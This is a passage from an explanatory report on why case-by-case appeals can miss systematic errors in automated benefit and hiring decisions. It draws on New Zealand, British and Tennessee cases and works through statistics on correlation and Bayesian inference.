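# Systematic and Idiosyncratic Errors in Automated Decisions, and Why Case-by-Case Review Can Miss the Systematic Ones

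## How automated decisions are made and reviewed

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person without a human first judging the case. Tax authorities, benefit offices, banks and employers use such decisions to stop payments, refuse loans or turn down job applicants, often thousands of times a year. Someone who thinks a decision is wrong can usually ask the organisation to review it and then, if a public authority made it, take it to a tribunal or court. Nearly all of these checks are case-by-case reviews, which examine and correct one decision at a time.

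When a rule in decision-making software contains a flaw, the software repeats the same mistake in every case that meets the flaw's conditions, so the error is systematic rather than peculiar to one case. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients in this way, and British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters on flawed figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. In both countries, individuals contested their own cases for years before the authorities conceded.

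### What counts as an automated decision

Legal definitions of an automated decision depend on how much a human was involved. Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has a simpler test. As the public job-market service Työmarkkinatori explains to its users, a decision is automated if no natural person reviewed and approved it.

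The two tests can give different answers about an official who approves whatever the software proposes. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), software drafts some decisions for the officer handling the case, and PRH does not count these as automated. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets a stricter test in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this test, human involvement is meaningful only if the person has the authority to change the outcome, is trained in the system's limits and considers the data behind the decision. The person must also be involved in this way in every case, before the decision takes effect.

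Real offices often fall short of that. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes one example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a program that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the program. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This presumption is sensible for tracing errors, since a faulty recommendation that officers nearly always follow affects about as many cases as a faulty automated decision.

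The software itself may be very simple. A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, distinguishes three kinds of automation. In the first, programmers turn written rules into code, such as a rule that denies a benefit to anyone with income above a threshold. Data matching is a variant of this, in which the program compares two sets of records, such as the earnings a claimant declared and the earnings an employer reported, and acts when they disagree. The other two kinds use machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from examples. The second kind copies the past judgements of human assessors, as essay-marking software does. The third searches data for patterns that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay.

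Much official automation still follows written rules. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, uses no learning systems in its automated decisions and passes any case that needs individual assessment to an official. The ICO even excludes some fixed rules from its definition of automated decision-making. When a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept and a terminal rejects the others, the ICO considers that a human made the decision and the machine only applied it. This distinction matters for data protection law but much less for this report, because a badly written rule repeats its mistake as consistently as a badly trained model does.

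### From input data to the courts

An automated decision starts with data about a person, such as answers on a form or records from another office, and mistakes can enter at this stage. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an American system for allocating home care whose form had a field for foot problems. An assessor entered that one person had none because the person was an amputee, and the form had no place to record the amputation.

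A rule or model then turns the data into an outcome. Programmers may misread the policy they are coding, or may have to settle points it left vague and so end up making policy themselves. A learned model may make errors because of flaws in the examples it learned from. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations on contesting government decisions, that a probabilistic tool will get some cases wrong even when no one has made a mistake.

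The person then receives a notice, usually a letter. Landau and colleagues treat this notice as the precondition of any challenge, because the person has to learn that an automated process decided the case, and enough about how it did so to know what evidence would answer it. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO asks organisations to go beyond a general account of how the system works and explain the particular decision, including which factors contributed to it and whether third-party data influenced it.

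In Britain, the *Social Security Act 1998* allows a computer to make a benefit decision if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. Australian law has a similar provision. However, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has stressed that it automates processing steps and not decisions. JUSTICE still concluded that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors.

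A claimant who objects must first ask the department for a mandatory reconsideration, normally within a month of the decision letter. According to the government's guide *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, the office that made the decision looks at it again and sends a second notice with its reasons and the evidence it used. The claimant needs that notice to appeal to the Social Security and Child Support Tribunal, usually within another month. The tribunal is independent of government, and a judge listens to both sides. It received 46,000 appeals between April and June 2026 and had 129,000 cases open at the end of June (*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, 2026). The cases it closed in that quarter were on average 37 weeks old. Further appeals go to the Upper Tribunal, which corrects errors of law, and then to the Court of Appeal.

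The Upper Tribunal's *TR & Anor v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (ESA)* (2025) describes a benefit claim that still had no final answer eight years after it was first refused. The claimant, known as TR, had applied for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit towards the extra costs of disability. Human case managers decide PIP claims. The department refused hers in May 2017 and again on reconsideration in July, and she did not appeal. Two rulings in other people's cases had meanwhile led the department to re-examine past refusals, and it invited TR to take part. In August 2022 it told her that the rulings did not affect her case, and in October 2023 a tribunal agreed. The Upper Tribunal held in 2025 that the lower tribunal had made an error of law by asking only whether the two rulings applied, when it should have asked whether TR qualified for PIP. It sent the case to a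 fresh tribunal.

### Review before a decision takes effect, and after

The ICO uses "human involvement" for the part a person plays before a decision takes effect and "human intervention" for the review an affected person can demand afterwards. Involvement has to cover every case. Because intervention happens on request, an organisation cannot satisfy the right to it by spot-checking a few decisions of its own choosing.

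Whether a public authority must give people a hearing before it stops their benefits is an old question in American constitutional law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it held by six votes to two that disability benefits could stop without a full hearing beforehand. The existing procedure already drew on doctors' reports and questionnaires, and disability benefits, as FindLaw summarises the reasoning, do not depend on financial need as welfare does. Under the test from that case, courts weigh the person's interest against the government's burden, and consider how likely a mistake is and how far extra procedure would reduce that risk.

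The government's review workload grows with the number of decisions. If a careful review takes half an hour, an office that refuses 10,000 people a year would spend 5,000 hours checking every refusal in advance, but 1,000 hours if it waited for objections and a fifth of those refused objected. Checking every refusal first would also lose much of the speed that the organisation bought the software to gain. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists quicker decisions, consistency and the capacity to run larger operations among the benefits of automation, but also warns that errors "can scale quickly". British law has recently moved towards relying on safeguards such as review after an objection. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the rules that took effect on 5 February 2026 introduced a more permissive regime in place of a general prohibition that had narrow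 exceptions.

In Finland, software decides the cases that meet the conditions for automation and passes the rest to a human, according to *Automated decision-making*, a page from the country's Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus). This handover helps with cases that look unusual, but it helps less when a flaw makes a case look ordinary. The software then decides the case itself, and a human checks the decision only if an applicant who was refused asks for a review. The EDPS cautions against assuming that systems will recognise the limits of their own competence and hand over control.

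### What the reviewer has on the desk

In that check, the reviewer looks at one applicant's case and usually decides only whether that refusal was right. The ICO wants the reviewer to have all the relevant data the system used, any evidence the applicant adds, and the power to change the result. An organisation could meet all of these demanding standards without ever asking the reviewer whether other applicants had been refused for the same reason.

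According to the Upper Tribunal, a tribunal takes the minister's place as of the day of the original decision and decides the whole matter afresh. Under *Part I Decisions and Appeals* of the 1998 Act, it may not take account of circumstances that arose after that decision, so TR's new tribunal must consider her health as it was on 26 May 2017. A tribunal need not consider issues that the appeal does not raise. It may choose to do so, but this carries risks for the claimant. In the Upper Tribunal case *NK v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the minister supported a claimant's complaint that a tribunal had not consciously exercised this discretion and had not given adequate warning that it would probably take away an existing award.

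A reviewer's orders are also limited to the individual case. An official reconsidering a refusal, or a tribunal, can replace it with an award. The Upper Tribunal can set aside a tribunal's decision and send the case back, as it did for TR, to judges who can reach the same result again. None of these orders by itself changes the software or reopens another applicant's file. The re-examination that brought TR back into the system was the department's own administrative exercise.

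A reviewer can also correct a result without learning what went wrong. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice*, benefit decisions are overturned on appeal for various reasons, including when the claimant brings new evidence or speaks in person at the hearing. A judge who believes the claimant doesn't need to find out how the original decision was made.

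### An invented benefit office

A hypothetical benefit office uses software that refuses 10,000 applicants a year, and officials review a refusal only if the applicant objects. Figures for the UK's Personal Independence Payment (PIP) give realistic proportions for how often people challenge decisions and succeed. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made 3.6 million initial PIP decisions after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025, according to its *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). Claimants asked for reconsideration of 20% of these decisions and appealed against 7%, and tribunals overturned 3% at a hearing.

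If the same shares applied to the invented office, it would have 2,000 reconsiderations, 700 appeals and 300 refusals overturned at a hearing each year. Officials would change roughly another 320 refusals on reconsideration and concede about 130 more after the applicant had appealed but before the hearing. About 9,250 refusals would stand, and no human would have examined 8,000 of them. The comparison is rough because the PIP figures include awards as well as refusals, and people who have received nothing probably object more often.

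Suppose the software treats a one-off payment, such as a tax refund, as income that arrives every month, and this mistake causes 2,000 of the year's 10,000 refusals. If these applicants object as often as everyone else, 400 of them ask for reconsideration. Even if reviewers notice the mistake in all 400 files and award the benefit every time, the other 1,600 applicants still go without money that the law entitles them to. If nobody changes the program, that number reaches 8,000 after five years, even though every review was correct. Delay adds to the number, because the office sends out about 7,000 more refusals in the 37 weeks that an average benefit appeal now takes.

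The arithmetic does not fully explain how a flaw that affects thousands of people can persist when every review is done properly, because it leaves out most of what would decide this in a real office. It is based on the assumptions that a reviewer with one file can recognise a fault in the program, that people harmed by the fault object as often as others do, and that 400 identical corrections could pass through the same office without anyone connecting them.

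## What makes an error systematic, idiosyncratic or correlated

Suppose the invented benefit office wrongly refuses two people on the same morning. The software counted one applicant's tax refund as monthly income. The other applicant earns £900 a month, but a clerk typed £9,000. Both receive the same letter, and a tribunal would correct both refusals with the same order. But the office will also refuse the next applicant who has had a tax refund, whereas the clerk will probably type the next applicant's earnings correctly.

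The refund error is systematic because its cause would produce the same mistake in every case that shares certain features, here a one-off payment in the applicant's records. The typing error is idiosyncratic because its cause is peculiar to one case, decision-maker or occasion. Neither definition depends on how large the error is, whom it favours or how many people it has affected, so the refund error was already systematic when it had affected only one person.

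Errors are correlated when one wrong decision means that others are more likely to be wrong too. A systematic flaw produces strong correlation, but errors can also be weakly correlated. If an office's most experienced staff are out sick for a week, their replacements will make more mistakes than they would have. Each replacement may make different mistakes, but the errors still cluster in that week.

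Whether an error is systematic or idiosyncratic can depend on how much of an organisation one looks at. An official who wrongly believes that students cannot claim a benefit will refuse every student, so the error is systematic within that official's caseload. In an office of fifty officials, the error is idiosyncratic to one of them, and a student has 49 chances in 50 of avoiding it. When one software system replaces all fifty, it handles every case, so a similar error in the software is systematic across the whole office.

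### Two failures under one New Zealand law

In 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wrongly stopped people's payments in two ways under the same law. The law, passed in 2025, requires some beneficiaries to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks (1News, *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out*, 2026). The ministry began the checks in March 2026 and expects to carry out about 330,000 a year. It suspends assistance for anyone who does not respond in time.

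The Ministry of Social Development meant pensioners and veterans to keep the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs, even if they missed the deadline to confirm their circumstances. The law contained no such exemption. According to the ministry's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), this affected 16,270 people, and the largest sum owed to any of them was $301.06. *Winter Energy Payment update*, from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, says that those affected received a state or veteran's pension, also received another payment such as a disability allowance, and had recently had to confirm their circumstances. The error was systematic because any pensioner in that position who missed the deadline would lose the winter payment.

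The other failure was a backlog. The ministry had expected a third of respondents to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did, and each change took staff time. As staff fell behind, the ministry suspended payments to some people who had returned their forms when asked. It counted 2,460 such people on a main benefit, owed $390 on average, and 11,990 receiving supplementary assistance, owed $140 on average. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* (2026) reports that the two groups overlap.

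Two people on the same benefit could have returned identical forms on the same day and had different results, depending on when staff opened each form. The errors were still correlated, because the overload raised the risk for everyone whose form was in the queue. The procedure also had a systematic flaw, because it let a suspension go ahead while the person's form was still unread. The ministry could have prevented these suspensions, however slow its staff were, by extending the deadline for anyone whose form had arrived.

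The difference mattered when the ministry tried to find the people it had harmed. It announced a figure of 14,862 for the winter payment in August, the month its leaders learned the full extent of the problem. *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), from the AI-powered news site News Wire, reported that the ministry had no figure for the backlog because the information was in individual client files. Staff eventually went through 51,000 files one at a time. When an error is systematic, an agency can find the people affected by searching its records for the relevant features, provided that the records contain them. Even so, the first winter count missed two groups, one of which was 588 people who had received a review form although the ministry had already suspended their supplementary assistance for another reason, according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was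 raised inside MSD in April* (2026).

The winter payment also raises the question of what makes a decision wrong. On 30 April, two days after the season's payments began, a staff member asked about the suspensions. Over the next three months other staff, clients and MPs' offices asked too, and the ministry kept answering that the system was working as the legislation required. The ministry's own review later called that answer "technically correct", News Wire reports. A reviewer who applied the law as written would presumably have upheld every suspension, because the mistake was in the law.

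An earlier drafting error in the legislation for the same payment had the opposite effect. The 2017 legislation did not cover everyone the payment was meant for, and the ministry paid 25,760 people a total of $3.4 million to which they had no legal entitlement, according to the NZ Herald. Those payments were consistent with the policy, which the 2026 suspensions defeated even though they were lawful. Any count of wrong decisions therefore depends on whether they are judged against the statute or the policy.

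### Bias, noise, discrimination and frequency

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised a similar-looking distinction in their book *Noise* (2021). They divide error into bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the scatter of the errors around that average. The two combine in a simple equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

To see why, write each error as the average error b plus a deviation d. Its square is b² + 2bd + d². The deviations add up to zero because b is the average, so the middle term vanishes when averaged over all decisions. The average squared error is therefore b², the squared bias, plus the average of d², the squared noise.

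Systematic errors that cancel on average count as noise, so bias and noise don't correspond to systematic and idiosyncratic error. Suppose a program underpays every parent by £20 a week and overpays everyone else by £20, and the office has equal numbers of each. All of these errors are systematic, but their average is zero, so there is no bias. The noise is £20, and the mean squared error is 400, the same as if the program underpaid everyone by £20. A manager who watched only the average payment would not notice the errors.

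Kahneman and colleagues also measure noise by giving the same file to several professionals and comparing their answers. The program has no noise by this measure, because it always gives the same answer to the same file. It does have a bias of minus £20 for parents and plus £20 for everyone else, which an investigator would find only by separating the two groups. Idiosyncratic slips can also add up to a bias. If officials sometimes forget an allowance but never pay it twice, the average payment will be too low even though each slip has its own cause.

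Discrimination is a separate matter. Discrimination law concerns people who fare worse because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. A program that misreads tax refunds may hurt men and women of every background equally, so it can pass a statistical test of fairness between groups while wronging the same individuals every year. Discrimination can also occur without any error in applying the rules. Officials who correctly administered a statute that paid women less would discriminate in every case.

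The definition also doesn't depend on how common an error is. A systematic flaw that affects one case in 5,000 would cause two of the invented office's 10,000 yearly refusals, while typing errors, which are not systematic, might cause up to 200 if clerks made them in 2% of files.

RNZ's *Hundreds of pensions affected by IT error* (2026) describes a narrow flaw that affected about 200 New Zealand pensioners in January 2026. One man with a small Canadian pension phoned to ask where his New Zealand payment was, and learned that the ministry had suspended everyone with a Canadian or Dutch pension. The ministry told the journalist Susan Edmunds that a fault in the system that updates overseas pension rates had stopped some payments and made others incorrect. One systematic cause can therefore have several symptoms. The cases share the faulty step, here the assessment of an overseas pension, but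 the outcome can vary with the rest of the person's file.

### Chance, manuals and false records

A language model that chooses its words partly at random may refuse an application on one run and grant it on the next. Suppose a model wrongly refuses files from self-employed applicants in 30 runs out of 100, and comparable files from employees in 2 out of 100. Which self-employed applicants it refuses on a given day is random, but the tendency is systematic because something about self-employment makes a wrong refusal fifteen times as likely. For such models, the definition has to include causes that produce the mistake in a stable share of the cases with a given feature, as well as causes that produce it every time. An official who reran one refused file would see the model grant it 70% of the time, and could easily take the refusal for a fluke.

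Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, draw a related distinction for models that learn from examples. Training usually involves random choices, so two models trained on the same data can differ. Retraining on the same data with new random choices will often remove an error that came from those choices, but it helps very little if the error came from the data. Their example is a small group of qualified people who happen to be missing from the training data. Because nothing in the data shows that these people are qualified, every model trained on it may reject them and still have high overall accuracy.

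Systematic errors do not require a computer. If an office's manual misstates a rule, officials who follow it faithfully will repeat the mistake as reliably as software would. An unwritten rule that colleagues teach one another can have the same effect, because it is also a shared cause. In 2020, New Zealand's benefit staff were wrongly telling some people who had lost their jobs that a redundancy payment delayed their benefit. RNZ (2020) reported in May that the ministry had assured its minister that its guidance, training and IT system contained no errors, and that it had found no systematic problem. But a former case manager told RNZ that he had challenged the "accepted practice" while working in a regional office.

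The ministry had drawn a random sample of 185 files that mentioned redundancy. In 56 of them the applicant had received a redundancy payment, and staff had given 5 of those 56 the wrong answer, according to a June report by RNZ (2020). That error rate, about 9%, would result if one case manager in eleven applied the wrong rule every time, which is a systematic error, or if every case manager slipped once in eleven files, which is an idiosyncratic one. To tell which had happened, the ministry would have had to check whether the mistakes clustered in particular offices or with particular staff.

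The same ministry once sent a student a letter saying that food was not an essential need. It apologised for the error and reminded staff to select the correct reasons when declining a request, according to The Spinoff's *ministry apologises after beneficiary told food not an essential need*. Thousands of people turned out to have been told the same thing, according to the headline of The Spinoff's *MSD told thousands food was ‘not an essential need’* (2026). These errors could be unrelated, but something the officials shared, such as the list of reasons they chose from, probably made this mistake easy to make. Calling an error idiosyncratic is a claim about its cause, and further cases can show that claim to be wrong.

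A false record about one person is harder to classify. If a tax office attaches a stranger's earnings to someone's file, every agency that uses the file may refuse that person for years. These errors are highly correlated with one another, but they are idiosyncratic because their cause is peculiar to one person, and they are not evidence about anyone else's file. Correcting the file at the source would end all of them. By contrast, the home-care form with no place to record an amputation caused a systematic error, since other amputees would have had the same false record.

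### Whether any error is systematic under some description

A sceptic can object that whether an error is systematic depends on how one describes the case. The clerk who typed £9,000 might make the same mistake in every case exactly like that one, handled by the same clerk at 4.55 on a Friday after a sleepless night. With a sufficiently detailed description, every error would recur in every case that fits it, and so every error would count as systematic.

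A sufficiently detailed description of an applicant fits only one case. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, so in an office with 10,000 refusals, most refused applicants will be the only one with their combination. If one of those refusals was a mistake, it is trivially true that the office made a mistake in every case with those features. The definition of a systematic error therefore needs features that other cases could realistically share, which excludes a description that picks out one person or one moment.

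The features must also be independent of the error. "Cases in which the clerk adds a zero" is a general description, but it only restates the mistake, so nobody could use it to pick out the affected files before checking the amounts. "Cases with a tax refund" does pick out files in advance, and an investigator can test it by submitting ten invented applications with refunds and ten otherwise identical ones without. If the software refuses only the applications with refunds, the refund is causing the refusals. By contrast, if the clerk types ten more files showing £900, most or all will probably be correct.

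By this standard, the New Zealand backlog contained a systematic flaw, because "the form had arrived but nobody had processed it by the deadline" is a general description that staff could have checked in advance. A pattern found in old errors still has to be tested on new cases, because someone who searches a handful of past mistakes for a shared feature will nearly always find one.

Some cases will still be borderline. A clerk who regularly misreads a handwritten 1 as a 7 makes a systematic error, but one limited to that clerk's files and one kind of handwriting. The distinction between systematic and idiosyncratic errors still holds, because this error differs from broader systematic errors in how many cases it affects.

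### What correlation does to the number of errors

Suppose an office makes n decisions, each with the same probability p of being wrong. Score a wrong decision as 1 and a correct one as 0. The variance of a single score, a measure of how far it tends to fall from its average, is s² = p(1−p). The variance of the total number of errors is the sum of all these individual variances plus the covariance of every pair of decisions, counting each pair in both orders. There are n(n−1) such ordered pairs, and if the average correlation between two decisions is r, their average covariance is r·s². Adding the parts gives:

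variance of the number of errors = n·s² + n(n−1)·r·s² = n·s²·(1 + (n−1)r)

For 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 2%, s² is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The expected number of errors is 200 whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) depends heavily on the correlation.

| Average correlation | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance that a second decision is wrong, given that one is |
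|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 200 | 14 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 141 | 3% |
| 1 (one shared cause) | 200 | 1,400 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.01 between errors has little effect on any two decisions, but it matters across 10,000 decisions because they form about 50 million pairs. A correlation of this size can arise, for example, in an office whose underlying error rate changes from year to year, averaging 2% with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If a single shared cause determined whether every decision was wrong, the correlation would be 1, with a 2% chance that all 10,000 decisions were wrong and a 98% chance that none were.

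A fixed flaw in software determines which of the software's decisions are wrong, so the errors are not random. The probabilities describe what someone knows before finding out whether the flaw exists, as when an office is about to install a program or a reviewer is opening a first file.

A higher correlation between errors leaves the average harm unchanged but makes disasters more likely. If errors are independent, the office can expect about 170 to 230 errors a year and can hire enough reviewers to correct them. With a correlation of 0.01, a bad year could bring 500 errors. If all errors depend on one cause, no realistic number of reviewers could cope with a year when that cause occurs. Correlation over time also concentrates harm on individuals. Someone who renews a claim five times, with an independent 2% risk of wrong refusal each time, has about three chances in a billion of being wrongly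 refused all five times. If the cause is a permanent feature of the person's file, the first wrong refusal makes the other four nearly certain.

Correlation can make errors easier or harder to detect. If all 10,000 decisions depend on one cause, its failure would be obvious in the totals, because the number of errors would jump from zero to 10,000. But a year without errors is only weak reassurance, because an office with that vulnerability would still have a 98% chance of one. Even at a correlation of 0.01, one year's 10,000 decisions provide only about as much information about the process's long-run error rate as 99 independent decisions would (10,000 divided by 1 + 9,999 × 0.01). Checking more files from the same year would give a more precise error rate for that year but add little information about the next.

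An average correlation can also hide where the errors are. Suppose the 10,000 cases fall into 50 groups of 200, such as people with a particular kind of overseas pension. Each group has a 2% chance of a flaw that makes all 200 decisions wrong, independently of the other groups. The average correlation over all pairs is only about 0.02, because most pairs come from different groups. The expected number of errors is again 200, with a standard deviation of 198, and 36% of such offices have no errors. If a reviewer does find an error, the other 199 people in that group have received wrong decisions too. The reviewer can identify them from that one file only by knowing which group the case belongs to. Without that knowledge, the error gives little reason to suspect the next file in the pile.

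### When several institutions share a model

The same reasoning applies across organisations. If five lenders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular borrower, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same model, the chance is 10%. Computer scientists call this shared dependence algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even when nothing goes unusually wrong. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each can rank candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared and more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next name on the same list, including any mistakes in it, whereas a fresh ranking would give it an independent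 chance of spotting a good candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, even though the two hires together are worse than if both firms had used their human evaluators.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the dangers are smaller than critics suppose. Raghavan co-wrote both papers. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without work as separate algorithms do, though probably different people. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of not getting a job under either arrangement. They add that the earlier result assumes independent errors, which is unrealistic because human recruiters share prejudices and algorithms learn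 from overlapping data, and researchers have measured such shared errors in language models. In their simulations, a single algorithm that averaged many separate estimates did better than the separate estimates, although they concede that building one may be impractical. They take more seriously the worry that a shared algorithm explores too little and so keeps overlooking good candidates about whom it has little information. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that, in the hiring markets it models, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

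The reply about exclusion depends on the fixed number of places, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it fails where there is no such limit. If every film award used the same ranking, one actor could win them all. Benefits owed by law to everyone who qualifies also have no fixed number of places. When two agencies use the same faulty income check, the people it wrongly excludes lose both benefits, and nobody else receives them instead. The case against monoculture is therefore stronger for public entitlements than for hiring. Hedden and Raghavan also note that discrimination and other faults may be easier to find and remove when every outcome can be traced to a single algorithm, and this advantage applies to entitlements too.

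## What a single appeal can reveal, and which cases are appealed

A shared algorithm makes faults easier to remove only if someone notices them. In most offices the people best placed to do so are the reviewers who hear objections, but there is a general argument for expecting them to miss a systematic error. It has four premises:

1. One case rarely shows whether its error is systematic.
2. Reviewers see few cases, and those few are unrepresentative.
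3. A reviewer may rely on the same data, software or assumption that caused the error.
4. A correction changes the result in one case and leaves the others alone.

If these premises hold, a systematic error can persist even though every reviewer does the job properly.

Each premise describes an obstacle that some systems may not have. An official who can see how a program reached its decision may recognise a faulty rule from one file, and a court that can strike down a regulation can change every case decided under it at once. The Horizon prosecutions are the best-known example of reviewers relying on the system that produced the error, and Robodebt is the best-known example of errors being corrected only in individual cases.

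A flaw that affects many cases also gives reviewers many chances to find it. The refund error in the invented benefit office causes 2,000 wrong refusals a year, and about 140 of those applicants would appeal. If each appeal independently had a 1% chance of leading someone to the flaw, there would be a 76% chance that at least one did so within the year. The argument that case-by-case review can miss such flaws therefore depends on obstacles shared by many appeals. For example, if a tribunal doesn't record why its judges reverse decisions, that information is missing in all 140 cases.

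### How much one successful appeal reveals

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to measure what a reviewer can learn from one case. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds of a flaw = old odds × (probability of the evidence if there is a flaw ÷ probability of the evidence if there is none)

Suppose that, based on experience with similar programs, an office's new software has a 5% chance of having a systematic flaw, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that appeals succeed 60% of the time without a flaw and 80% of the time with one. A successful appeal is then only 1.33 times as likely with a flaw as without one (0.8 ÷ 0.6). After a judge allows one appeal, the odds of a flaw rise to 1.33 to 19, and the probability rises from 5% to about 6.6%.

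A judge who kept count over many appeals would learn more, but slowly. Each failed appeal halves the odds that the flaw exists, because 20% of appeals fail if it does and 40% fail if it doesn't. If the flaw exists and eight appeals in ten succeed, it takes about 32 appeals to raise its probability to 50%.

The reason for a reversal can be much more informative than the result. Suppose reviewers record the ground for each reversal, and "treated a one-off payment as regular income" normally accounts for 2% of reversals but would account for 50% if the software had that flaw. An official picks a successful appeal at random and finds this ground. The ground is 25 times as likely if the flaw exists, so the probability of the flaw rises from 5% to about 57%. A second file with the same ground raises it to about 97%. The two files count as separate evidence only if nothing but the flaw could link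 them. If one advice centre wrote both appeals from the same template, the second adds little.

These results depend heavily on how common the ground usually is:

| Usual share of reversals on this ground | Probability of a flaw after one match | After two matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57% | 97% |
| 10% | 21% | 57% |
| 20% | 12% | 25% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |

A judge with one file does not know which row applies. To find out, someone has to pool the grounds from many appeals, or at least have heard enough similar cases to have a rough idea. The records also need enough detail. If a claimant brings a letter explaining the refund and the judge only ticks "new evidence", the record looks the same as those of hundreds of unrelated cases.

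Reviewers who can see how the program reached its answer do not need these statistics. If the calculation shows a single refund entered as income for all twelve months, the reviewer can infer that the program will make the same error for the next applicant with a refund. Landau and colleagues recommend that government systems keep enough records to reproduce any decision from the same inputs. A reviewer could then rerun the case without the refund and see whether the result changed.

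*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) reports that earlier American benefit systems lacked the audit trails that would have helped people work out the reason for a decision. Colorado's system applied more than 900 rules, some of which had no basis in law, such as the income and asset limits it used to end Medicaid coverage for patients with breast cancer. A reviewer who saw only the decision would have had little chance of guessing which rule was at fault.

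### Whether people with good cases select themselves

Tribunals would see only 7% of the invented office's refusals, but that would matter much less if the 7% included nearly all the mistakes. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gave an economic reason to expect something like this. People who lose a case often have information about whether the decision was a mistake. A right of appeal uses this information at low cost, because the higher tribunal hears only the cases that people bring to it. Shavell thought this also explained why the law lets the losing party start an appeal instead of leaving the tribunal to choose which decisions to reopen.

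Shavell gave the exact condition for this to work in a footnote to his *Reply to a Comment* (1996). Let Rc be what a person expects to gain from an appeal if the decision was wrong, Rn what the person expects to gain if it was right, and c the cost of appealing. If

Rc > c > Rn

then people appeal if and only if the decision was wrong. Suppose a benefit is worth £3,000, and an appeal succeeds 80% of the time against a wrong refusal and 10% of the time against a correct one. Then Rc is £2,400 and Rn is £300, and any cost between the two will separate good cases from bad. If appealing costs only £100, everyone appeals, but a £500 fee would deter the people with bad cases. If it costs £3,000, nobody appeals, and a subsidy of £1,500 would bring back those with good cases.

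Edward Schwartz objected that the judges in this model ignore what they could infer from the appeal itself. If only people with good cases appealed, a judge could reverse every decision without reading the file, and people with bad cases would then start appealing too. Shavell replied that judges are not supposed to reason this way. The teachers of civil procedure he consulted agreed that a judge who cited the existence of an appeal as a reason to reverse would be acting improperly, and perhaps committing reversible error. This restraint is sensible when a judge is deciding one person's case, but unhelpful for finding a flaw in software, since an unusual number of appeals from people with tax refunds would be good evidence of one.

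The condition also requires reviewers who can tell wrong decisions from right ones. A reviewer who relies on the same faulty source as the original decision may uphold wrong and right decisions equally often. Rc then equals Rn, and no fee or subsidy can separate the two groups.

People also weigh only their own gain when deciding whether to appeal. In the New Zealand backlog, the ministry owed an average of only $140 a person in supplementary assistance, but about $1.7 million in total. Many people would not think $140 worth a formal appeal, although finding the fault would have been worth far more to everyone affected together. Systematic errors that take a little from each of many people are therefore especially likely to escape review.

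### People who do not know, or cannot afford, to appeal

Shavell's original article also considered litigants who are unsure whether a mistake occurred. Many people were in that position in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a class action over TennCare, Tennessee's version of Medicaid, the U.S. public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. In 2019 TennCare launched the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), software built by Deloitte that can decide whether someone qualifies without human intervention. In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held in a *Memorandum Opinion* that programming errors and design defects had led TennCare to overlook categories under which people qualified, and that parts of its notices and appeals procedure broke federal law. The following month, an *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the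 Judgment* (2024) clarified that the ruling was neither final nor appealable.

When TennCare moved its records into TEDS, it placed some people in the wrong household and so gave them the wrong address. It merged DiJuana Davis and her five children with another family that had the same case number, and sent their letters to the wrong address. When nobody replied, TEDS ended their coverage. Davis found out only when she phoned three days later, and the agent told her, incorrectly, that her only option was to reapply.

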